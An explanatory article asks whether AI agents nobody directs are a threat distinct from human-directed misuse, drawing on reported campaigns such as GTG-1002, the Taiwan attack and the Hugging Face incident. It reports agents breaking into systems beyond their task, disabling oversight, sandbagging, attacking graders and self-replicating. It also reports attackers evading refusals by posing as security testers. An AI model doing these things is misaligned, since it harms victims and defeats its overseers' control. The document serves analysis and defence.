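# Autonomous AI Agents on the Open Web and Human-Directed Misuse: Whether the Threat Is Distinct

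## Background: agents, model weights, worms, botnets and automated fraud

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. People use agents to write software, fill in forms and run errands online. Some researchers and developers worry about an agent operating on the internet that nobody directs and nobody can stop, which they regard as a new kind of threat. Others see familiar cybercrime done faster, or badly contained software carrying on with its task. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how an agent works, what keeps it running, and what people contribute to older kinds of online crime, which are already largely automated.

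### How an agent works

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goal and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of advising someone. A chatbot that gives tips to a hacker ranks low on that scale, while a system that carries out the whole intrusion on one general instruction ranks high. *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, makes a sharper distinction between workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in code beforehand, and agents, in which the model picks the next step as it goes. This distinction is more useful for questions of control, because nobody can tell in advance from an agent's code what it will do.

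*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. The model only turns text into more text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, handles everything else. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then produces output, a process called inference. If the output is a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, and control then returns to the user.

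Suppose someone asks an agent to reserve a certain book at a certain library branch.

1. The harness sends the model the request, together with a description of the browser commands available.
2. The model outputs a command to open the library's catalogue. The harness opens the page and adds its text to the prompt.
3. The model outputs a search for the title. The harness runs the search, and a list of editions comes back.
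4. The model selects an edition and then a branch, and the harness clicks on each in turn.
5. A confirmation page appears. The model outputs a sentence telling the user that the book is waiting, and the loop ends.

The user asked for the book and approved none of the clicks.

Toner and colleagues gave an agent this errand at a workshop in May 2024, and it got both the title and the branch wrong. On earlier tries it had once picked the correct title but not the correct branch, and once completed the whole errand. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but long tasks can still fail for the same reason. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ steps all succeed with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, a twenty-step errand succeeds about 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds about 82% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because the result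 of each one goes back into the prompt and the model can correct a mistake, which is much of the reason a loop works better than a fixed script.

The harness keeps the agent's record of its task. Codex sends the entire history with every request, and when the history grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces it with a condensed version. An agent therefore needs a harness running somewhere and a machine somewhere performing inference, and it stops if either one stops. However, Codex's harness can send its requests to any service that follows the same technical format, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as able to use different models. An agent that loses its model could therefore continue with another if somebody changes a setting and has access to a second service. An agent with a command line might conceivably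 change the setting itself.

People can also build stopping points into the loop. Anthropic mentions pauses for human feedback and a maximum number of cycles. Codex has rules on when to ask the user before running a command, and a sandbox that restricts which files and network connections a command can reach. Bolin writes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, and tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

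*AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), published by Hugging Face, the company that hosts the best-known library of downloadable models, grades systems on five levels by how much control the person keeps. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes new code and runs it. Hugging Face considers the system to be in control at that level and recommends that nobody build such agents. "Control" here means deciding what happens next. A person who decides none of the steps may still own the machine and be able to switch it off. In many of the cases that people call "rogue", a person has one of these two kinds of control but not the other.

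### Where a model runs

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine the model's output for a given input. The US telecommunications agency NTIA distinguishes two ways of using them. Under the usual commercial arrangement, the weights stay on the machines of the developer or a cloud partner, and the customer sends and receives text through a website or programming interface. The company can look for signs of abuse and close the account. Further requests then fail, and an agent built on that account has no model to continue with.

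Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it on their own computer or on one rented from a cloud firm. The developer cannot see what these users do, has no account to close, and cannot take the files back. A hosting site may delete them, but people who already have copies can pass them on by other means. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central distributor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also treat release as irreversible in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer would have about as little control over stolen weights, though as of December 2025 Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

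A running copy can still be stopped. Inference needs memory and processing power, and the largest models need a lot of both. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying such models takes substantial hardware and expertise. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests work. A cloud firm that cuts off a customer's machine stops whatever was running there, even though the model files remain available to everybody else, but it cannot shut down a small model running on someone's home computer.

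Open weights also let users alter the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a person with the weights can undo much of that training by fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples). The altered copy can then circulate as freely as the original. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

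Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because no substantial evidence yet shows that releasing model weights openly makes it worse than proprietary release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. This position sits a little awkwardly with their own point that a developer who releases weights gives up the ability to restrict access, monitor use and withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, abilities available today only through an account with a company will be available in downloadable files fairly soon.

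### Worms, botnets and automated fraud

Harmful software that runs without constant human attention is much older than language models.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry reproduces the US government's definition, "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program". Unlike a virus, a worm doesn't have to attach itself to another program. According to the engineers' association IEEE, a single released worm can infect thousands of machines within minutes if conditions are favourable. Someone has to write the worm, choose the weakness it exploits and release it, but little human work is needed after that. The worm then runs on other people's hardware, at their expense. If the author built in no way to send it commands, they can't order it to stop. Worms are a precedent for harmful software that runs without human direction,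 although an ordinary worm can only use the methods its author wrote into it.

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that carry out an operator's commands. According to the US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *Botnet*, criminals take over the machines with malicious software and manage them remotely. The owners may not notice, because an infected device otherwise works normally, as IEEE's *Botnet* page explains. NIST lists spam, attacks that knock websites offline, and the theft of passwords and card numbers among the uses. The operator picks the target, pays for whatever the hijacked devices don't supply, and decides when to stop. A 2007 industrial standard, quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Botnet* entry, defines a botnet as a collection of bots "which run autonomously", and then notes that the originator can control them remotely. Both are true, because each device acts with nobody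 at its keyboard while the whole network serves one person's purpose, so the word "autonomous" gives little indication of who is in charge.

The operator commonly sends orders through a command server, also known as a command-and-control server. LearnLearn's *Glossary of Terms*, written for students, defines it as a central machine that sends instructions to the devices in a botnet and receives data back from them. A person has to obtain this server, keep it online and supply the instructions. Devices that lose contact with it stay infected but get no new orders from it.

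Automated fraud is deception or theft for money in which software performs the repetitive part. The software may send the same false message a million times, or try stolen passwords on one website after another (credential stuffing), often from a botnet's hijacked machines. People choose the scheme, buy the stolen data, provide the accounts that receive the money, and give up when the returns no longer cover the costs. AI models can now write the messages. Bengio and colleagues regard the use of AI in scams and blackmail as well documented, but note that systematic data on how common it is are scarce.

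Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, distinguish agents from earlier online automation by how much people decide in advance. Their examples of earlier automation are lawful programs, such as trading bots and systems that buy advertising. People gave these programs a fixed objective and a bounded set of actions, so an observer could list most of what they might do. An agent receives a goal and works out its actions as it goes, so the person's intention is more general and is formed longer before any particular act. The contrast also applies to a simple worm or a password-trying script, whose author chose every method in advance.

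### Capability and propensity

An agent's ability to work out its own actions does not determine what it will do. Capability is whether a system can do something if it tries, and propensity is whether it tries without being told to. Bengio and colleagues treat these as separate conditions for a loss of control, and add a third, a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. For example, one model might be able to rent a server but never do so unprompted, while another might try at every chance and fail the identity check.

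Experiments often mix what models can do with what they tend to do. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal, told them to achieve it "at all costs", and saw them disable a simulated oversight mechanism. This is good evidence that the models could do it, but much weaker evidence that they would do it on an ordinary task, because the instruction prompted much of the behavior. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two. Some have scored below their usual level when told that a high score would lead to restrictions, so tests can underestimate capability too.

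A model's propensity also varies with the task and with the instructions in the harness, and anyone who holds the weights can change it by fine-tuning. A person could build an agent to resist control and then leave it running unattended. Its behavior would still originate with a human, as a worm's does, even though nobody was directing it any longer.

In a botnet or a fraud scheme, people supply the goal, the money, much of the infrastructure and the decision to stop. An agent without a human operator might find substitutes for some of these, or it might run only until a bill falls due or a host closes an account. It is therefore an open question whether such an agent is a new threat or an incomplete version of the existing one.

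## What separates human-directed misuse from an agent that nobody directs

To judge whether an agent without an operator is a new threat, one first has to know which agents lack an operator. The word "autonomous" gives little help. Journalists and security firms use it for an agent that takes many steps without approval, for an agent that nobody is watching, and for an agent that nobody can shut down. An agent can be any one of these without being the other two. It is clearer to drop the word and ask three questions about each incident:

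- Who chose the harmful act?
- Who is watching the agent?
- Who can stop it?

A person chose the harm if they ordered the act itself ("copy this database") or if they set an aim that plainly includes harm ("get what you can out of this ministry") and left the details to the agent. The agent chose the harm if the model came up with the act while working on something else. For an agent, "chose" means that the step came from the model's output and no instruction called for it, and implies nothing about minds or wishes.

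Watching an agent means seeing what it does soon enough to react. An owner who skims a summary once a month isn't watching. The company that supplies the model may be watching, if its monitoring software raises an alert and somebody reads it.

A person may control an agent even when those who want to stop it, such as its victims, cannot. A thief who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can end the operation by turning it off. The police can't do so until they find him, and the model's developer can't do so at all. Anthropic has seen people move to open-source models after its safeguards or bans got in their way, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). After such a move, the developer can no longer stop the operation, but the operator still can.

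The answers give four cases:

- Human-directed misuse is harm that a person intends and pursues with an AI system as the instrument.
- An out-of-scope action is a harmful or unauthorised act that an agent chooses while working on a task a person gave it, though nobody ordered the act.
- An unattended agent is one that nobody is watching but that its owner or host could still stop.
- An uncontrolled agent is one that no person or organisation directs and that none can stop by an ordinary act such as closing an account.

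An uncontrolled agent is one that nobody directs and nobody can stop by an ordinary act. Such an agent isn't necessarily indestructible. Police forces, cloud firms and network operators might well get rid of it by working together for months, as they have done with botnets. In practice, the two conditions usually hold together, because anyone who can send an agent new orders can normally order it to stop.

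"Human-directed misuse" and "out-of-scope action" describe where a harmful act came from, while "unattended" and "uncontrolled" describe who, if anyone, supervises or controls the agent. An agent can fall under two of the four terms at once, and an unattended agent may be doing no harm. A single operation can also include both misuse and out-of-scope action. If a thief sends an agent to rob one company and the agent also wipes a hospital's server without being told to, the robbery is human-directed misuse and the damage to the hospital is an out-of-scope action.

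An agent can also move from one case to another while its program stays the same. Suppose a man sets an agent to send scam messages from a rented server and reads its reports every evening, which is human-directed misuse. When he goes on holiday and stops reading the reports, the agent is also unattended. While he is away, it breaks into a payment firm to get a better list of addresses. He never asked for the break-in, so it is an out-of-scope action. If the agent then copies itself to machines he doesn't know about, and nobody else can reach all of them, it has become uncontrolled. This can be reversed, since a host who finds the last working copy can switch it off.

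### GTG-1002: people in charge of a mostly automated attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of people directing agents in a real attack. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it closed accounts as it identified them and notified victims and authorities.

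The operators built a framework around Claude Code, the programming agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude, and connected it to ordinary open-source tools for testing network security. The framework split an attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude, recorded the results and moved the campaign from one phase to the next. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

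A campaign ran roughly as follows.

1. An operator entered a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and services without guidance, often for several targets at once.
3. Claude looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, checked that the code would work and wrote up its findings. An operator read them and approved the attack.
4. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tested where each one gave access. Operators reviewed the haul and authorised entry to particularly sensitive systems.
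5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. An operator approved what to take.
6. Claude documented everything along the way, so that an operator could resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access on to other teams.

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than anybody can type. It also took in a lot of data but produced little text, which Anthropic reads as a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

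This is good evidence that no person was steering each step, but weak evidence for a particular percentage. Anthropic doesn't define a unit of effort, and "tactical work" and "total effort" are different totals, even though the two estimates add up to a hundred. Its worked examples suggest another figure. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Comparing low estimates with low and high with high, people account for about 3 to 5 percent of the time. But Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, and any hours the operators spent elsewhere building the framework, picking targets and checking results would raise their share.

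Claude's findings needed a fair amount of checking, because it often overstated them and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside analysts raised few detailed doubts. *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), a collection from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that Anthropic did not reveal how it detected the campaign or attributed it to China. Jason van der Schyff, a fellow at the institute, credits the operators' skill at evading safeguards and sees no sign of an unusually powerful model. He thinks that splitting their activity into harmless-looking pieces kept the model from having the context that would have given them away, which fits Anthropic's own description of the framework. The trade publication CyberScoop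 later wrote that researchers had noted how much human work the supposedly autonomous campaign still required.

The security firm Irregular accepts the account and goes a little further. Its *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes the model as running most of the intrusion from end to end and calls the campaign a step change from earlier attacks. Irregular isn't impartial, however. Furze's *Rogue AI*, a commentary on the incidents of summer 2026, mentions that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all use the firm to test their models' hacking abilities.

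None of this affects the answers to the three questions. The operators chose the harm when they entered a target. They checked on the work at the decisive points and could have ended any intrusion by withholding approval. Anthropic could also stop the campaign, and did so by closing the accounts. These answers would have been the same if people had done only 1 percent of the work, because the operators' power to veto didn't depend on how much of it they did. Similarly, a botnet's operator does almost none of the sending in a spam campaign but still controls it.

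However, human approval provides less control when the approver doesn't fully understand what he is approving. An operator who spends two minutes on a machine-written summary, some of it possibly invented, can halt the attack but may have a poor idea of what he is allowing. GTG-1002's operators kept the power to decide, but it is less certain that they understood each decision.

### Less supervision, same direction

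GTG-1002's way of working spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that state services, criminal gangs and lone individuals used the same methods. Anyone can now download a framework that provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build. In most of the hacking operations in the report, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

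People paid less attention to the steps between setting a goal and reaching it. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had agents test its malicious software against security products. When a product detected the software, the agents altered and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operator mostly intervened to refine the instructions behind these workflows. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion collective ShinyHunters gave agents a general goal, such as using a certain stolen password, and often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. In one of their operations, agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

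GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates, ran thirteen agents on a schedule to gather public military and government material. Some of the collection and research continued while the owners were away. These agents were unattended in the sense given above, but they served an espionage operation whose aims people had set, and Anthropic closed the accounts.

Stolen access makes it harder to say who can stop an agent. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates ran their attacks for about three weeks on an AI access key (a code that lets software use a paid account) stolen from a victim, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The rightful owner of a key could have ended the operation by cancelling the key, but probably didn't know that anyone else was using it. To an outsider, the attack looked like the owner's own activity.

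A single attacker can now operate on a large scale. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* relays the firm Gambit Security's finding that one person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government bodies from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Gambit counted hundreds of millions of stolen citizen records. The volume of activity might have suggested a large team, but this was a clear case of human direction by one person with two commercial subscriptions.

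These cases are a biased sample because Anthropic chose the most notable and new ones, and it can observe only people who use its own model, which requires an account or a stolen key. Agents running on downloaded models would not appear. The sample shows that heavily automated attacks usually have a person behind them when a commercial model is involved, but not how often that is true elsewhere.

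The best-known attack with downloadable models took place in July 2026. The Israeli firm Dream reconstructed the operation, which targeted a government in Asia, from an archive of nearly 1,400 files (about 160 megabytes) that the attackers had left online. The *Financial Times* identified the victim as Taiwan. The attackers used open-source models with two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. Over about four days, in twelve waves with up to eight agents at a time, the system mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026).

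Much of the press described the attack on Taiwan as autonomous, and Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* reports that experts believed it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. The accounts closest to the evidence describe less autonomy. Dream, the firm that examined the files, called it a "near-autonomous attack", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described a hybrid of manual operations and attacks assisted by AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that somebody had to choose whom to attack, set an objective and give the directive. Dream declined to share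 its data with Reuters, so the details rest on its reading of the files alone.

Even on the cautious reading, the people did less during this attack than GTG-1002's operators had done. The system ranked possible routes of attack by how many steps it had confirmed and how likely a dead end was. Before its most successful move, from cracked accounts into internal systems, it calculated a 99 percent chance of success, and 84 of the 85 accounts then worked. It discarded seven of its own false findings and searched security publications for new methods when it got stuck. If Dream is right, software in the Taiwan attack did much of what GTG-1002's operators did at their approval points, where they read the findings, discarded bad ones and decided whether to proceed.

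The human work had shifted to preparation. Dream stresses that simply running a model would not have been enough, and that a system of this kind has to be carefully adjusted to its task, with much tuning of how the agents coordinate and make decisions. The operators also got past the models' refusals by presenting the job as an authorised security test. This reliance on preparation made the operation resemble a worm, whose author makes the decisions before releasing it.

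The choice of later targets is harder to classify. The operation expanded from its main targets to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream says "the attacker" expanded it, which could mean that a person added names to a list or that the system added them itself. Even if the agents picked the nuclear agency without anyone naming it, it would be odd to call this an out-of-scope action, because a person who sends agents to steal what they can from a government has ordered that kind of harm. The operation as a whole was human-directed misuse, possibly unattended for long stretches, and no model developer had an account to close.

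### An agent whose owner loses interest

The definitions are harder to apply when a person starts an agent and then stops being involved. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of system that would make this common. The paper defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and manages the resources it needs to keep itself running, and that plans and acts online without a person's continuing involvement. It has four properties. It works without real-time oversight. It obtains and spends enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down. It can change its behaviour as conditions change.

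Qu and colleagues arrange the way there in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | The sponsor stops the program or withdraws its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds money, buys its own services and earns at least its running costs | The host shuts down the machine or account, however much money the agent has |
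| 3. Replication-persistent | Sets up new copies and moves its keys and memory to them | Others remove copies faster than the agent starts new ones |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and adopts changes to its own strategies, tools and code | Nothing that one organisation can do alone |

An owner might launch an agent to earn money by writing articles, then get bored and stop checking on it. At level 1, the agent is unattended and stops when the owner's card expires. At level 2, it could run for years, but it would still be unattended, because the hosting firm could shut it down at any time. The owner's neglect starts to produce an uncontrolled agent only at level 3 and above.

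Even then it depends on who holds the money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent's copies. Each copy may have its own wallet and keep everything. All the copies may share one wallet with the developer, who can then hinder them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy may keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus into one shared with the developer, as a kind of tax. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since these give people a reason to build such agents. With a shared wallet, an owner who has lost interest in the agent can still cut off its money, so the agent may be merely unattended. If he loses the key to the wallet, he can no longer do this, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Under the tax arrangement, a person could receive a regular income from an agent that he neither directs nor can stop.

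A self-sovereign agent therefore differs from an uncontrolled one. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by what it can do, and its developer may still be present. An uncontrolled agent is one that people have lost or let go. It doesn't need to earn money if it can run on hijacked machines. A self-sovereign agent also wouldn't have a purpose of its own in any deep sense. Qu and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that pursue a goal set by the developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and don't rewrite it. In such a case, "nobody directs it" means that nobody is directing it now.

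The article-writing agent could also become harmful without anyone deciding it should. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to raise its income may find that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. The first fraudulent message would be an out-of-scope action by an unattended agent. If the owner then noticed the extra money, guessed where it came from and let the agent continue, the same conduct would become human-directed misuse, even without any new instruction from the owner.

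Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and attribute this partly to the difficulty of earning enough money. They count Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, as a partial example.

### A criminal's agent after his arrest

Suppose a fraudster runs an agent that sends phishing messages, and the police arrest him. If the harness runs on a computer in his flat, unplugging the computer stops the agent. If it runs on a server he rented under a false name, with model usage billed to a stolen key, the agent keeps running. It may go on collecting passwords, although nobody reads its reports or will use what it collects.

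Qu and colleagues mention an extreme fictional example, the novel *Daemon*, in which a program continues after its creator's death and recruits people to commit murders. The real cases are more modest. GTG-10007's agents worked while their owners were absent, GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malicious software after detection, and the political hacker's operation ran for a month at other people's expense. Nobody has shown all three together in an agent whose owner had permanently left, but none of them obviously requires the owner to return.

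After the fraudster is arrested, his agent is unattended. The hosting firm can delete the server, the owner of the stolen key can cancel it, and the fraudster can help by telling the police where to look. The harm is still human-directed misuse in its origin, since he chose it. But no person is now in a position to change the plan, call it off because the risk has risen, or accept an offer to stop. Threats and negotiation work on a person who is making decisions, and no such person now directs the agent, so investigators have to find the machine.

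Blame and control are separate, though the phrase "human-directed" tends to conflate them. Qu and colleagues note that the law generally places liability on developers, deployers or operators. They expect harmful acts to become harder to trace to one of these people as an agent changes its methods and copies itself. The fraud is easy to trace to the fraudster, but an entirely new kind of crime that his agent took up a year after his arrest would be harder to trace to him.

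### A lawful task with an unlawful step

In the remaining hard case, a respectable company gives its agent a lawful job, and the agent breaks into somebody else's system to finish it. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of hacking skill. The company is present, may be watching, and can stop the agent. Only the choice of the harmful act falls outside human direction, which makes this an out-of-scope action.

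Smaller examples show why that choice can be hard to locate. Furze asked an agent to upload draft posts to his website. It didn't have the password, so it opened a browser, requested a one-time login link, found the link in his email, and created a new credential for itself with full permissions. He had at some point allowed each of these steps but had never imagined them in that order. He also describes an Australian whose personal agent cancelled another gym member's booking because the booking system accepted cancellations without checking who was making them. Furze's agent harmed nobody, but the second agent deprived a stranger of a booking, even though its owner had presumably wanted only a place in a class.

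Some people object to any suggestion that the agent chose. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) says Anthropic's agents did exactly what people had told them to do, and a security specialist in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* argues that poor containment is no evidence of a decision to escape. Both remarks are compatible with calling an action out-of-scope as defined above, because the definition depends on what the instruction covered, not on intent. The company can still be responsible for a break-in it never ordered, much as it can be for a crash caused by a badly maintained lorry.

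The more troublesome objection concerns vague instructions. An operator who tells an agent to "pass this test" hasn't ordered a break-in, but one who adds "by any means" comes close to permitting it. As instructions become more permissive, an out-of-scope action at some point becomes misuse, and nobody can say exactly where. A dishonest operator could exploit this by keeping instructions vague and later claiming that the agent acted on its own. A reasonable criterion is whether the operator would have stopped the action had they foreseen it. Logs sometimes settle this, for example by showing that the operator saw similar actions earlier and either allowed them or added a rule against them.

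### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut proposed another division in October 2026, into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In their ordinary sense, these headings sort incidents by which boundary an agent crosses, while the three questions sort them by the people involved. Most of his headings can therefore fall under more than one of the four cases.

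| Sourbut's heading | Ordinary sense | Corresponding cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking in | An agent enters a system that belongs to somebody else | Human-directed misuse if a person ordered it, as with GTG-1002; otherwise an out-of-scope action |
| Breaking out | An agent gets past the limits of the environment meant to contain it | Usually an out-of-scope action; the owner or host may still be able to stop the agent |
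| Full escape | An agent keeps running beyond the reach of its owner and hosts | Uncontrolled agent, whether or not a person built it for that purpose |
| Insider infiltration | An agent works against an organisation from a trusted position inside it | Human-directed misuse if somebody planted or subverted it; otherwise an out-of-scope action, often by an unattended agent |

The two schemes serve different purposes. Sourbut's headings help a defender with an intruder in the network work out which boundary has failed, which is the first thing the defender has to know. They don't distinguish a spy's agent from a careless company's agent, even though a phone call might stop the company's agent but not the spy's. The difference between breaking out and full escape matters most for the idea of an uncontrolled agent. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face in a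 single episode, but during an evaluation that OpenAI was running and could end. To escape fully, an agent would also have needed somewhere else to run and a way to keep running there.

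## The argument that agents without a controller are a distinct threat

Nobody has yet found an agent running beyond everyone's reach, so the claim that one would be a distinct threat depends on reasoning as well as on incidents. Critics say that the people who make the claim skip most of that reasoning. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Greg Notch of the security firm Expel, who complains that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept becomes reality. Written out, the steps are:

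1. Agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody ordered.
2. An agent could keep itself running without a sponsor, by copying itself and obtaining computing power and money.
3. Once it was running, the measures that stop human criminals (arrest, deterrence, seizing a server, closing an account) would not stop it.
4. So defences built for human-directed misuse leave a gap.

The evidence for the three premises is uneven. Real events support premise 1, such as those in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Laboratory tests support premise 2. In one study of self-replication, the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6 to 81 percent within twelve months, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study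 finds*. Premise 3 is mostly inference, since Anthropic has not yet seen a full "rogue replicator", according to Scripps News.

### Origin in a test of capability

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave premise 2 its standard form. They worked at METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, as a cluster of abilities. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

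- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

ARA is therefore broader than autonomous replication, which covers only copying the weights and harness and starting the copies.

The definition does not require a model to steal its own weights or otherwise escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if the weights leaked. A developer might find in testing that a model can't get out of the company's network, and conclude that it could never survive on its own. That conclusion would no longer hold if a thief copied the weights or the developer published them, since the model wouldn't have to break out of anything. The new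 holder could also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that it didn't display in the developer's tests.

RepliBench, a later set of tests, does include escape. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divide autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems (exfiltration), replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Exfiltration is irrelevant for an open-weight model because anyone can download the weights.

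Kinniment and colleagues worried about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) mainly because it would make a model's possible effects much harder to bound. An evaluator would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies of the model could do over years. The copies might spend their earnings on more copies, improve their own harnesses or perhaps train successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale. However, they wrote that ARA could amplify harm from systems that people deploy on purpose as well as from systems acting on their own. They were measuring a dangerous ability and did not claim that only agents without a controller could have it.

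Kinniment and colleagues also deliberately left out propensity. When a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. The results therefore don't support premise 1, and at the time they gave little support to premise 2. Four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude attempted twelve tasks, all easier than full ARA, and completed only the easiest. An agent that was supposed to phish a particular Harvard student researched someone else with the same name. The researchers judged these agents far from capable of ARA, but said they could not rule it out for the next generation of models from their tests.

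### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the strongest recent statement of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

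Amodei's forecast is narrower than many headlines suggested. He describes what a swarm could be capable of if it had greater abilities than the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and were about as badly aligned (about as prone to pursue things its developers didn't want). He doesn't say that such a swarm will exist or that it will attack. The forecast is hard to refute by waiting, because it may have been right about capability even if nothing happens.

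Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, dates the essay to 12 September 2026. The six-to-twelve-month period therefore ends between 12 March and 12 September 2027 and has not yet run out. When outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary causes, including a router installation at the aviation regulator and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, and reports no evidence of malicious AI.

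Amodei supports this argument with the Hugging Face attack and the pace of AI progress. He says that the agents in the attack went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He also says that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He combines the two points by considering the same misbehaviour in more capable agents.

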